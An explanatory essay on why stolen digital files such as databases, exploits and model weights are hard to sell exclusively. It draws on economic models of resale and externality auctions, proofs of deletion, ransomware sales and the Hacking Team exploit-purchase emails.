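# Why a copyable stolen file is hard to sell exclusively

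## Why being the only holder gives a stolen file its price

A thief who sells a stolen computer file keeps a copy that is just as good. The thief can sell the file again the next day, and so can the buyer. The buyer of a stolen painting may never dare to show it to anyone, but can be sure that nobody else has it, because the thief had to give it up to sell it.

Economists call a file a non-rival good because one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Many buyers also care about who else has the file. They will pay extra, called an exclusivity premium, for an exclusive sale, in which the seller promises that nobody else will get it. But a buyer has little reason to believe that promise when a thief makes it. The same problem affects the trade in stolen databases, in code for breaking into phones and, potentially, in model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up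 a trained AI model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, and a copy runs as well as the original.

The basic analysis comes from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which asks whether competitive markets produce enough new knowledge. Arrow observed that without legal protection, an owner of information cannot simply put it on the market, because a single buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and end the owner's monopoly. The owner can keep the monopoly only by using the information and selling it to nobody. Arrow added that this may not be worth much, because others may be better placed to exploit the information. The same is true of many thieves, since someone who copies a drug company's research files rarely owns a laboratory.

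### Three reasons for a buyer to offer less

Suppose a thief offers a car maker a competitor's unreleased designs for $1 million and promises to sell them to no one else. If the car maker pays and another manufacturer offers $600,000 for the same designs a week later, the thief loses nothing by accepting, because the first payment has already arrived. The car maker can foresee this, so it offers less than $1 million. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when breaking it later would be profitable.

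Sellers who compete with their buyers have their own reason to limit sales. In the model of *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025), information that raises the buyer's chance of a correct decision by ε is worth ε to the buyer and reduces the seller's payoff by τε, where τ measures how exposed the seller is to the competition. An intelligence service that still uses a stolen file has a high τ. For a thief who only wants money, τ is about zero, so this loss does not discourage another sale.

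Resale would remain a problem even if the thief were completely honest, because a buyer can sell the file and still keep a copy. The car maker could recover part of what it paid by selling the designs to a parts supplier for $200,000, and the supplier could then do the same. Every sale creates another possible seller, and *Reselling Information* (2020) shows formally that buyers who expect a cheap copy later will not pay a high price now.

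The buyer's need to inspect the file also makes it hard to sell. If someone offers a bank the source code of a rival's trading program, the bank cannot tell whether the code is genuine, complete or any good until its programmers have read it, and once they have read it, the bank no longer needs to pay. This is Arrow's paradox of disclosure. A purchaser does not know what information is worth until he has it, but by then, in Arrow's words, "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow expected buyers to fall back on the average value of similar information in the past.

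*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the consequences of paying the average. If three sellers hold files worth $10,000, $50,000 and $90,000, and the buyer cannot tell them apart, the buyer offers $50,000. The seller with the best file leaves, which lowers the average to $30,000 and gives the seller with the middle file reason to leave too. The argument is stronger when a thief can demand a ransom from the victim instead, and weaker when the thief has no other use for the file and would still rather have $50,000 than nothing.

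*From Extortion to E-commerce* (2025), by the security company Rapid7, describes how the ransomware group WarLock advertises stolen data with sample files and a statement of how much data there is. Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's files and demand money. A sample is fair evidence that a theft took place, but poorer evidence about the rest of the data, because the thief chose the sample.

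In theory, cryptography offers a better option. Secure computation lets parties who distrust each other compute on private data without revealing it, so a buyer could run a test on the file and see only the result. *Raziel* (2018), a design for private contracts on blockchains, includes this as a practical solution to Arrow's paradox but acknowledges that it slows the computation. Buyers who only send queries and never receive the file also cannot resell it, but that protection ends once the thief delivers the file.

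### What lawful sellers have and thieves lack

Companies that sell films, software and market data face the same problems and still make money. Copyright forbids their customers from passing on copies. A contract can bind the seller to a single customer and set a penalty for breach, and an audit clause lets one side examine the other's records. Courts can enforce both. An identifiable company that depends on future sales also has a lot to lose if a customer catches it cheating. For the inspection problem, *Conditional Recall* points to the legal system and a mediator, such as an intellectual property lawyer or another trusted third party.

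Arrow thought that law could only partly protect exclusive ownership of information. Productive use of information reveals some of it, employees take what they know to other firms, and it is very hard to define where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. A lawful buyer can therefore lose exclusivity too, but has someone to sue.

No court will enforce a thief's promise to sell a stolen file only once. Criminals do use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods are delivered. This protects the buyer from paying for nothing and the thief from delivering the file without being paid. If the third party also checks the file, that eases the inspection problem but gives one more person a chance to copy it. Escrow also can't enforce a promise of exclusivity, which has to hold for years after delivery.

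Go-betweens may also have loyalties that their clients cannot see. Ransomware victims hire negotiation firms to bargain with hackers. According to Krebs on Security's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026), US investigators have identified executives at two such firms who had unusually close relations with the extortion group ShinyHunters. Sources told the site that one of these executives helped the group run a website for pressuring victims. These are only suspicions so far, and a negotiator is not an escrow agent, but both depend on the trust of two sides that cannot check on them.

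A forum seller with a long record of satisfied customers has a reputation to protect, which probably deters some crude fraud. But reputation is a weak guarantee of exclusivity, partly because a group's name can outlast its members. According to Krebs on Security, the main operators of ShinyHunters in 2019 were criminals living in France. Police arrested them one by one, and control of the brand eventually passed to a teenage hacker from Amman. A promise made by the earlier members would mean little to their successors.

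The other reason is that cheating harms a seller's reputation only if it is discovered. LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, is the best documented example, because British police infiltrated its systems and took control of them in February 2024. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports that after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's leader publicly apologised and said the group had blocked the attacker. But the affiliate stayed until the police operation, built 127 attacks, entered 50 negotiations and collected several ransoms. If LockBit could hide for more than a year that it had lied publicly about a notorious attack, a seller should find it even easier to hide a second, private sale of a file.

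Thieves still promise exclusivity. The ransomware group Rhysida holds seven-day auctions and says it sells each dataset to one buyer. Its advertisement for data it claimed to have taken from Maryland's transport department, priced at 30 bitcoin, read "no reselling, you will be the only owner" (Protos, *Stolen Maryland Transit Administration data at auction for 30 BTC*). In August 2026 the group set a starting bid of 30 bitcoin, then about $2.3 million, for what it described as 5.79 terabytes of Berlin government data (Antoniuk, 2026, *Berlin says it won’t pay ransom after hackers steal government data*). Both figures are asking prices, so they don't show what buyers paid. Rapid7 put full or partial sales at about 67% of Rhysida's 224 claimed attacks, which would mean that many buyers accept the risk of resale. But the count depends heavily on the group's own claims, and a dataset marked "sold"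 on its site may have had one buyer, several or none.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

The thief could try to make the file more like the painting by deleting every remaining copy after the sale, but the buyer would want proof. A thief who secretly saved another copy could send the same evidence as one who deleted them all, such as a video of the deletion, a log or a picture of an empty folder, so the buyer could not tell the two apart. *Proving Erasure* (2019) makes the same point about a server that stores a customer's data. The server cannot prove that it did not secretly keep a backup, because copying ordinary data is undetectable.

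*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions a limited form of proof of deletion that works if the holder's memory has a known limit. The checker fills the whole memory with fresh random data and asks for it back. A device that returns all of it had no room left for the old file. Assuming a known limit is reasonable for a small sensor but not for a thief, who can buy another disk.

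Quantum physics permits a stronger proof of deletion, since nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state. The sender encodes a message in quantum particles so that the receiver can either read it or make a different measurement that destroys it, and the results of the destructive measurement certify the deletion. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, greatly reduced the number of particles this takes for a long message. They also state that such proof is impossible for classical data. A stolen file is classical data, already stored on ordinary disks before any buyer appears. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) likewise concludes that cryptography cannot enforce the deletion rules in European Union and California privacy law against a dishonest company.

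A victim who pays hackers to delete stolen data is in effect paying to become the only holder again. The school software company PowerSchool made such a payment after a hack in December 2024. Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy, notes that the company received a video of the hackers deleting some of the data. *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025) reports that in May 2025 someone sent extortion demands to PowerSchool's customers, along with data that the company believed came from the same theft. One demand gave the state of North Carolina 72 hours to pay 25 bitcoin. Dissent could not confirm who wrote it. The original hackers may have kept a copy or someone else may have obtained one, but in either case PowerSchool had paid without becoming the only holder again.

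A year later Instructure, the owner of the Canvas learning platform, made a deal with hackers who claimed to hold data on 275 million people. DW (2026) quotes the company's statement that "the data was returned to us", but a thief can return a file and still keep a copy. The company also received "shred logs" as confirmation that the data had been destroyed. OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026) reports that Instructure acknowledged it could not be sure the data was gone for good. It had reason to be cautious, because the National Crime Agency had already established that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid.

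### Competing and independent buyers

How much the possibility of other copies lowers a stolen file's price depends on what the file is for. Some files lose value when others hold them. A government that learns where a neighbour's air defences are weak wants no one else to know, because the more widely the secret spreads, the sooner the neighbour will notice and repair the gap. Similarly, each additional user of an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to get into a device, makes it more likely that the software's maker will discover the flaw and fix it for everyone. Buyers of such files are competing buyers. A pirated film has independent buyers, because one household's copy doesn't make another's less enjoyable.

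In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) model sales in which a buyer can be harmed if someone else gets the object. Auction theory had long assumed that buyers care only about whether they get the object and what they pay. The paper uses π<sub>i</sub> for the value of the object to buyer i, and α<sub>ji</sub> for the harm to buyer i if buyer j gets it. If j would otherwise get the object, i will pay up to π<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>ji</sub>. A firm that would earn $5 million from a patent, and would lose $3 million if the patent went to its rival instead, will therefore pay up to $8 million for it.

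The object in that model is indivisible and goes to at most one buyer. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) studies information, which a seller can supply to everyone. In its game, each buyer gains by making the right decision and loses α times that gain when a rival makes it too. To see how this affects a thief's income, consider a simplified case with two buyers, where the right decision is worth $1 million and a buyer without the file always decides wrongly.

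| Harm from a rival's copy (α) | Value to a sole holder | Value to each if both hold it | Income from selling to both | Income from one exclusive sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $1m | $1m | $2m | $1m |
| 0.5 | $1m | $0.5m | $2m | $1.5m |
| 1.5 | $1m | −$0.5m | $2m | $2.5m |

If both buyers will have the file, each pays at most $1 million, because that is what having a copy is worth to them. An exclusive buyer also pays α times $1 million to keep the rival from having it. The thief wants an exclusive sale only when α is above 1. In the first two rows, the thief earns more by selling openly to both, and so loses nothing by being unable to make a believable promise of exclusivity. In the last row, a buyer who does not believe the promise pays $1 million instead of $2.5 million, and the thief loses the whole premium.

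Both papers assume that the seller can be held to the announced terms, but buyers have no way to hold a thief to them. Jehiel and his colleagues were prompted by the case of Ukraine, which inherited a nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia rewarded it with aid and debt relief for dismantling the weapons and selling them to nobody. In their model, too, a seller can earn the most by taking payments and not selling, if a sale would do enough harm to others. But a buyer can't check that a thief has deleted every copy of a file the way an inspector can check that a missile has been cut up.

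A thief doesn't need to promise exclusivity to buyers who value a file the same no matter who else has it, but those buyers can still resell it or give it away. A hundred households may each value a pirated film at the full price of a ticket, whoever else has seen it, and still pay the thief almost nothing once the first of them starts handing out copies.

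## Two economic models of selling what buyers can copy

Buyers who resell copies reduce a thief's income almost as much as households that give copies away. *Reselling Information*, which the economists Nageeb Ali, Ayal Chen-Zion and Erik Lillethun circulated from 2020 and published in 2024, calculates the size of this effect for independent buyers. For competing buyers, the natural starting point is the auction model of Jehiel and colleagues, in which a firm or a state will pay to keep an object away from a rival. Neither paper is about theft, and each leaves out what the other studies, so the two models have to be adapted and combined to apply to a stolen file.

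### What the first sale does to later prices

The smallest version of the resale model has one seller and two buyers, B1 and B2. The file is worth 1 to each buyer, whether or not the other has it. Each pair meets at random times, on average λ times a year, and everyone discounts future income at an annual rate of r. When someone who has the file meets someone who lacks it, they either trade immediately or wait to meet again. They set the price by Nash bargaining, which in this case splits the gain from trading now instead of waiting equally between them. Nobody can sign a contract about future sales.

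Suppose first that buyers cannot resell. By trading today at a price p, the seller avoids a delay in receiving p, and the buyer avoids a delay in receiving 1 − p, the part of the value that the buyer keeps. An equal split requires

p − [λ/(r + λ)]p = (1 − p) − [λ/(r + λ)](1 − p)

where λ/(r + λ) is the value today of one unit of money at the next meeting. Delay costs both sides the same proportion, so p = 1/2. The seller bargains with each buyer separately and collects 1/2 twice, which is half of the total value of 2.

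Now suppose that buyers can resell, and that B1 already has the file. B2 can get it from the seller or from B1. If the seller lets a meeting with B2 pass without a deal, B1 may meet B2 first and take the sale. B2 risks much less by waiting, because one of the two holders will soon turn up again. Under the same bargaining rule, the price becomes

p = r/(2r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10% a year and a file worth $100 to B2, this price is about $8 if each pair meets once a year, 82 cents if they meet monthly and 19 cents if they meet weekly. It approaches zero as meetings become more frequent, even though B2 never has two offers at once. This is a little surprising because, in a classic result of Peter Diamond's, shops can charge high prices despite competition when customers visit one shop at a time and searching takes time or money. In the resale model, sellers' fear of losing the sale outweighs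 this advantage.

If everyone expects every meeting to end in a trade, neither buyer wants to buy first, because whoever waits will get the second copy for almost nothing. The price of the first copy then falls towards zero too, and the seller earns next to nothing.

The seller can do better by picking a first customer, say B1, and refusing to deal with B2 until B1 has bought. B1 can no longer gain by waiting to be second, so B1 bargains as if resale did not exist and pays 1/2. The refusal is believable without a contract because the seller and B2 are jointly better off waiting. If they traded early, they would share a value of 1, and later sales would bring in almost nothing. If they wait, the seller expects 1/2 from B1, and B2 expects a nearly free copy worth 1, for a total of 3/2. The seller ends up with 1/2, compared with 1 when buyers cannot resell.

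The seller's loss from resale grows with the number of buyers. If n buyers each value the file at v, and the seller gets a share w of the gain from a deal, the seller earns nwv without resale and at most wv with it. Suppose twenty buyers each value a file at $50,000 and split the gain equally with the seller. If none of them could resell, they would pay $500,000 in total. If all of them could, the seller would get $25,000 from the first buyer and almost nothing from the other nineteen.

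The holders might try to keep the price up by leaving all further sales to one of them. But a holder who stands aside earns nothing, and the next buyer faces the full price, so both can gain from a private deal. The three economists use this temptation to prove that no such arrangement lasts in what the paper calls Markovian equilibria. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning, and in a Markovian one people's choices depend only on who has the file now, not on what anyone did earlier. The economists conjecture that the result holds more widely but do not prove it.

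For stolen files, the most doubtful assumption is that every buyer can find every holder. *Reselling Information* cites work by Arnold Polanski in which a seller does best when all trade has to pass through the seller, because buyers then cannot supply each other. Real thieves may sometimes come close to this, since an intelligence service that has bought a stolen file does not advertise the purchase, and another service that wants the file may not know whom to ask. The limit of one payment is probably too low for such sales and fits an open forum better, where the same people read every offer.

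### Payment before release

The three economists also found a way for the seller to recover the whole loss without a contract, which they call the prepay equilibrium. With two buyers, the seller withholds the file and lets one of them, B2, pay 1/2 in advance. This payment is unconditional, and B2 gets nothing for it at the time. If B2 pays, the seller sells the file to B1 for another 1/2. Once B1 has it, the price falls to almost nothing, and B2 gets a copy from the seller or B1.

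B2 has in effect paid for the right to be second, which saves it the 1/2 that the first recipient must pay. Only one buyer can have this right, so competition raises its price to about 1/2. The seller collects 1 in total, the same as if buyers could not resell. With n buyers, n − 1 of them prepay about wv each, and the last one pays wv for the file.

Buyers pay early because they expect copies to be cheap later, so the collapse in price benefits the seller. The scheme works without anyone punishing a cheat, because a seller who released the file too soon would lose the remaining prepayments. After the last prepayment, one full-price sale remains, and the seller can complete it only by delivering the file.

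Anonymous criminals would have trouble using this scheme, mainly because everyone in the model already knows that the seller has the file and what it is worth. In the example with twenty buyers, nineteen would each send $25,000 before any buyer received anything. A genuine thief would earn $500,000, but an impostor with no file could take $475,000 and disappear, so the buyers would have good reason not to pay. Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz, whose work the paper cites, studied sellers who release information gradually and collect payments along the way. Gradual release could help a thief prove that the file is real, but each useful piece would also give the early buyers something to resell.

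Buyers also need to know how many others have prepaid. *Reselling Information* suggests using a blockchain, a public record of payments where everyone can count the transfers to the seller's address. The seller could add fake transfers but would gain nothing, because each buyer expects to pay the same amount however many have paid before. This works as long as everyone knows who the possible buyers are. An earlier draft of *Reselling Information* acknowledges that the seller may be unable to collect from buyers who enter the market later. On a criminal forum, anyone can pose as a newcomer by opening another account. A buyer who expects others to prepay can therefore stay silent, wait for the release and pay the resale price. If enough buyers plan to do this, the seller collects very little.

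The earlier draft has another version in which the seller splits the information into pieces that are useless alone and sells each to a different buyer. Every buyer gets something for their money, but a piece that reveals nothing by itself is poor evidence that the other pieces exist.

Blockchains can also run smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically when agreed conditions are met. A smart contract could in principle fine a buyer for reselling, but according to the paper, it would almost certainly not detect a copy sold outside the blockchain.

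Rivalry between buyers would cause a different problem, because the resale model assumes that nobody is harmed when someone else gets the file. The 2020 draft says its main forces should remain when there is such harm, though they may become weaker or stronger. The later version cites a 1986 paper by Shigeo Muto, which shows that such harm can deter buyers from reselling. That would undermine prepayment, because a buyer who prepays is counting on cheap copies. If the first recipient is a competitor who refuses to share, the seller is the only source of the file and can charge for it again.

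### Paying to keep a file from a rival

In the auction model, the seller can profit from the harm a buyer suffers when a rival gets the object. The seller announces the rules of the sale, and each buyer then decides whether to take part. A buyer who refuses pays nothing but can still be harmed. Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller should therefore announce that if a buyer refuses, the object will go to whichever rival would hurt that buyer most.

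In this example, a seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to two rivals, A and B. Holding the file is worth 10 to each rival, and each loses 15 if the other holds it. We assume for now that both rivals believe whatever the seller announces.

The seller can earn the most by taking payment from both rivals and giving the file to neither. It tells each rival to pay 15 or the other will get the file. A rival that refuses loses 15 when the other gets the file, so paying is no worse, and a tiny discount makes it slightly better. Both pay, and the seller collects about 30. Criminals who ask a victim to pay for deletion are making a similar offer, usually to the party with the most to lose.

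In an exclusive sale, A pays 25, of which 10 is for using the file and 15 is for keeping it from B. The seller can't charge B anything, because B suffers the full harm anyway.

As in the earlier table, each rival pays only what its own copy is worth. That is 10 here, so selling a copy to each brings in 20.

The paper's formula gives the same figures for the first two plans. It starts with the sum of the worst harm that each buyer fears, here 15 + 15 = 30. A sale raises the seller's income above that sum only if the buyer's own value exceeds the harm that the sale would do to the others. A sale to A creates a value of 10 and a harm of 15, so it would reduce the seller's income by 5, from 30 to 25. The figure of 20 for two copies is not from the paper, because its seller has only one object.

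The most profitable plan depends on how much each rival loses when the other has the file. If that loss is h, the seller earns 2h by selling to nobody, 10 + h from an exclusive sale and 20 from selling to both. Selling to nobody earns the most when h is above 10, and selling to both earns the most when h is below 10. The income from an exclusive sale is always halfway between the other two, so with two identical rivals it is never the best plan for a seller whom everyone believes.

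An exclusive sale can earn the seller the most when the rival buyers differ. Suppose a large firm values the file at 30 and would lose 25 if a small competitor had it, while the small firm values it at 10 and would lose 5 if the large firm had it. An exclusive sale to the large firm brings in 55, which is the file's value of 30 plus a premium of 25 to keep it from the small firm. Selling a copy to each brings in 40, and selling to nobody brings in 30 because each firm pays to keep the file from the other. The large firm pays the exclusivity premium because it has the larger business to protect.

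The buyers pay 30 for nothing, even though neither would have lost anything if both had refused, because accepting is better for each buyer whether it expects the other to accept or refuse. If A expects B to refuse, A can accept and get the file for slightly less than 10, which leaves it with a small profit. If A expects B to accept, refusing would cost A the full 15. A simple agreement to boycott the sale therefore fails. An agreement is more likely to hold if the buyers can pay each other to keep to it, although Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller who anticipates a particular agreement can design the sale to tempt some buyers to break it.

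A real seller would rarely know how much each buyer fears the others. For this case, the paper gives an example with two buyers. Each buyer's private value for the object is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the harm each would do to the other varies over the same range. In the best auction, the seller refuses to sell to anyone whose value is below 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no harm, and so keeps the object in 9 cases out of 16. Even a buyer whose value is too low to win pays 3/8 to make a sale to the other buyer less likely. The seller expects to earn about 1.11, mostly because each buyer fears the other, while the best auction without harm would bring in about 0.42.

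### When nobody believes the promise

This income depends on the seller keeping to the announced rules. Suppose a thief sells the file to A for 25 and promises not to sell it again. B would still pay 10 for a copy, so the thief can sell to B as well and collect 35 in total. A has then paid 25 for something that improved its position by only 10. A foresees this and offers only 10 from the start, so the thief ends up with 10 from each rival.

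A would lose 15 if the thief also sold the file to B, who would pay only 10. A and the thief could therefore both gain if A paid another 12 for a promise not to sell to B. But A could not enforce this promise any more than the first one, so the thief could take the 12 and still sell to B.

Selling to nobody fails for the same reason. After collecting 15 from each rival, the thief could still sell each of them a copy for 10, so neither rival will pay for a promise not to sell.

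| Seller's plan | Income if both rivals believe the seller | Extra income from breaking the promise later | Income if both rivals foresee this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to nobody | 30 | At least 20 | 20, from selling two copies |
| Sell to one rival only | 25 | 10 | 20, from selling two copies |
| Sell to both | 20 | None | 20 |

The rivals gain nothing from their distrust in this example. Each ends up at −15 whether it pays a trustworthy seller to keep the file from everyone or both rivals buy copies. If both buy copies, each gains 10 from the file, loses 15 to the rival's copy and pays the thief 10. For someone trying to limit the spread of a stolen file, the commitment problem helps by reducing the thief's earnings, but it also leaves two firms with a file that would otherwise have stayed with the thief. Jehiel and colleagues expected something similar in general, writing that if a seller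 cannot commit to future actions, the outcome will probably be even further from what is best for everyone together.

Resale can reduce the thief's income further. By reselling to B, A would receive at most 10 and lose 15, so it has reason to refrain only if that keeps the file from B. Muto found that this kind of harm can deter resale. But if A expects the thief to sell to B soon anyway, A will lose the 15 in either case and may as well take B's money itself. The thief and A then undercut each other, and the price of the second copy falls towards zero, much as in the resale model. The thief can count on at most one payment, which is 10 with a take-it-or-leave-it offer and 5 if the two sides split the gain equally. A buyer who competes with neither A nor B has even less reason not to resell.

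The example simplifies both papers. In the resale model, people meet at random and share the gains, so a seller with equal bargaining power would receive only half of what a take-it-or-leave-it offer would bring. In the auction model, the object cannot be copied, but other economists have since studied goods that can be. Bonatti and colleagues point out that a seller can divide information among buyers more flexibly than a physical object, and *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes auctions for data in which the harms from several buyers add up. The example also assumes that A loses 15 if B has a copy, whether or not A has one too. If having a copy helped A defend itself, A would pay more than 10 for one.

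Lawful data sellers could write exclusive contracts, but many sell to anyone who pays. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) notes that free copying worsens any harm that one buyer's purchase does to another, and that real data markets usually do not guarantee unique ownership. On Snowflake's and Amazon's data marketplaces, sellers set a price for each dataset and buyers choose what they want. Sellers may accept this because, for most commercial data, a rival's copy harms a buyer less than having a copy helps, which would make selling to both the best plan.

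### A threat in place of a promise

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and inventions*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for sellers without legal protection. Their inventor has no patent, faces Arrow's paradox of disclosure and wants to sell to one or both of two competing firms. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, call this a "blackmail model". The inventor first shows the invention to one firm for free. That firm can then see what the invention is worth and could use it without paying, but it will pay to stop the inventor from revealing it to the competitor.

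Suppose the first firm would earn $100 million as the only user of the invention, and each firm would earn $30 million if both used it. The competitor would pay up to about $30 million to learn the secret. If the first firm offers the inventor much less than that, the inventor and the competitor can both gain from a deal. So the first firm has to offer about $30 million, which still leaves it with about $70 million. The inventor's threat to sell to the competitor is credible because carrying it out would be profitable. Anton and Yao say that even a seller with almost no wealth can obtain a significant share of the invention's value this way.

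This is a reply to Arrow's paradox, and it also shows why rivalry between buyers matters. The resale model leaves rivalry out, so the first buyer is happy to supply the second and the price collapses. In the blackmail model, the first firm wants to be the only user and will not willingly share the invention with its competitor.

A thief who only wants money can make the same threat, and loses nothing by carrying it out. It is harder for the thief to convince a buyer that it won't go to the competitor after being paid. In the blackmail model, the parties can observe the firm's profits from the invention and write contracts based on them, so the firm can offer the inventor a share of the profits it will make as the only user. An inventor who then told the competitor would destroy the profits being shared. A thief can't take a buyer to court for a share of its profits, and few buyers would show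 a thief their accounts. If the buyer pays a lump sum instead, the thief can then go to the competitor, as in the example with A and B.

Another method requires the seller to put money at risk. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) describes a seller who gives away part of an idea and accepts a contract to pay the buyer if the product fails. Buyers infer from this that the rest of the idea is valuable and compete to get it. The less money a seller can put at risk, the more of the idea the seller has to give away, and a seller with nothing to risk earns nothing. A buyer couldn't collect from an anonymous thief, even a rich one, because it couldn't find the thief.

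Payment in instalments could partly replace the missing contract. Suppose A pays the thief a little each month for as long as B does not have the file. The thief has a reason not to sell to B while the remaining payments are worth more than the 10 that B would pay. A has a reason to continue while the payments cost less than the 15 it would lose. A total between 10 and 15 therefore suits both, at least at first. But A has to be able to tell when B gets a copy. And once the remaining payments are worth less than 10, the thief will earn more by selling to B, unless the file has lost its value to B by then.

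## How exploit buyers pay for exclusivity: the Hacking Team emails

Buyers of exploits often pay in instalments and stop paying if the software's maker fixes the flaw. The maker publishes the fix, called a patch, so anyone can see it. This partly solves the problem of knowing when to stop, because buyers don't have to watch for other copies. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

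Much of the public evidence about these deals comes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015, hackers put about 400 gigabytes of its files online, including its email. In *Hacking Team* (2015), the security researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with about a dozen suppliers. Most had found the software flaws themselves or dealt with people who had, and several traded under their own names with written contracts. But like someone selling a stolen file, they had no way to prove exclusivity.

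### Miller's two sales

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Charlie Miller, 2007) describes the trade from the seller's side. Miller had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years and then tried twice to sell an exploit.

The first exploit used a flaw in a common Linux program. In 2006 a friend of Miller's with government contacts offered it to several agencies in return for 10% of the sale price. One organisation offered $10,000. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. It did not yet work on that version, so Miller handed it over for testing. Two weeks later the buyer still had not paid. Miller posted a cryptographic hash of the exploit, a short code computed from the file, on a public mailing list so that he could later prove he already had it. The hash could not make the buyer pay, though, and he settled for $50,000 whether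 or not the exploit worked on that version.

The second exploit, which Miller was selling for an acquaintance, used a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Offers started at $5,000, and the two settled on $12,000 from a foreign security company. They then learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery. Miller had been ready to send the exploit before the company paid.

Arrow's paradox of disclosure is unusually severe here because even a description can reveal a flaw. If a seller says that a flaw affects every version of a program since 3.21a, a buyer can examine what changed in that version and perhaps find the flaw without paying. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Vulnerabilities Brokerage International's zero-day portfolio*, saw the same risk in a broker's leaked catalogue, where some entries named programs small enough to search for the flaw. Miller suggested demonstrating the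 exploit on the seller's computer, with software the buyer had brought and installed. He conceded that this was slow and expensive and that a dishonest seller could tamper with the hardware.

Miller found no remedy for the exclusivity problem. The highest prices went to researchers who sold all their rights, but even a researcher who destroyed every file would still remember the flaw. A contract could require a refund if the researcher published the flaw, but it would be much harder to prove a private resale or a report to the software's maker under another name. Miller thought a trusted third party could help with payment and inspection but would not solve the exclusivity problem. He believed that personal contacts had helped persuade the buyer in his own sale that he would not resell.

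A researcher cheated by a buyer can threaten to publish the flaw, which would make the buyer's copy worthless. Miller called this "mutually assured destruction". The threat is weaker than the one in Anton and Yao's model, where the inventor profits by going to the competitor. A researcher who publishes a flaw earns nothing and can no longer sell it to anyone else.

### Why exploits wear out

Each extra user shortens an exploit's life, because every attack can leave evidence, such as a crashed program or a record of network traffic, that leads a defender to the flaw. If each user has a 5% chance of exposing a flaw in any month, the flaw has a 54% chance of staying secret for a year with one user, 16% with three, and about 0.2% with ten.

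Even friendly buyers compete with each other. Two allied intelligence services may not object to each other's spying, but each would prefer that the other not use the same exploit. *Vulnerability Bazaar* (McKinney, 2007) treats exclusive knowledge as a key part of a flaw's value, which stays at its peak only while very few people know about the flaw.

In January 2014, for example, Hacking Team bought an exploit for Flash, Adobe's software for playing video and animation in browsers. The sale was not exclusive, so other customers may have had the exploit too, but the flaw stayed secret for 18 months. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* describes how, after the leak, criminals added the exploit to exploit kits (packages of ready-made attacks) and Adobe patched the flaw. eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*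 cites research in which the use of an exploit rose as much as 100,000-fold after its public release. The leak also showed Adobe exactly what to fix, so heavier use was not the only reason for the patch.

Buyers who share a supplier can expose each other even when their exploits differ. Hacking Team used standard attack code that came with exploits from the French firm VUPEN. The security company Kaspersky published a report that seemed to track Hacking Team by this code, but other VUPEN customers also used it.

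### Prices with and without exclusivity

Hacking Team's most useful supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold it Flash exploits without exclusivity. It also dealt with exploit brokers such as Netragard and Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI), which resell exploits bought from the people who found or stole them. The table lists the best documented deals in Tsyrklevich's analysis.

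| Seller and date | Target | Terms | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toropov, October 2013 | Flash | Non-exclusive | $45,000 | Bought; Adobe patched the flaw in April 2015 |
| VBI, December 2013 | Windows | Exclusive | $95,000, down from $150,000 | Apparently never completed |
| Toropov, January 2014 | Flash | Non-exclusive | $40,000 | Bought; secret until the leak |
| Netragard, June 2014 | Adobe Reader | Listed as non-exclusive | $80,500, down from $100,000 | Bought; Adobe patched the flaw in May 2015 |
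| VBI, December 2014 | Firefox | Either | $105,000 exclusive, $84,000 non-exclusive | Another buyer took it |
| Toropov, April 2015 | Flash | Non-exclusive | $39,000 | Bought; patched within a month |

Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights. At that rate, a $45,000 exploit would sell exclusively for about $135,000, enough to make up for two further sales. VBI wanted only $21,000 extra for exclusive rights to its Firefox exploit, a quarter of the non-exclusive price. That makes sense if VBI thought it had about a one in four chance of finding a second customer. Tsyrklevich concluded from Toropov's prices that Toropov probably resold his non-exclusive exploits often, but cautioned that demand for Flash and Firefox exploits is hard to compare.

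These figures are what sellers asked for exclusivity, not what Hacking Team paid. Tsyrklevich identified no exclusive purchase that Hacking Team clearly completed. The $95,000 Windows deal came closest, but the emails about it tailed off before testing began, and VBI later listed the exploit as still available. Asking prices could also be far from what a buyer expected to pay. In a March 2013 email quoted in Computing's *Murky trade in zero-day malware uncovered*, Netragard told Hacking Team that an offer of $50,000 to $70,000 "would be a slap in the face".

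An exclusive exploit could also contain parts that other people already had. In March 2014 Netragard advertised a Flash exploit for $215,000 on exclusive terms. The exploit used a modified version of another exploit to escape the sandbox, the restricted area in which a program runs untrusted code. According to Netragard's catalogue, this sandbox escape had sold on its own for $120,000 without exclusivity. If another user had exposed the sandbox escape, the resulting patch might have disabled part of the exclusive exploit too.

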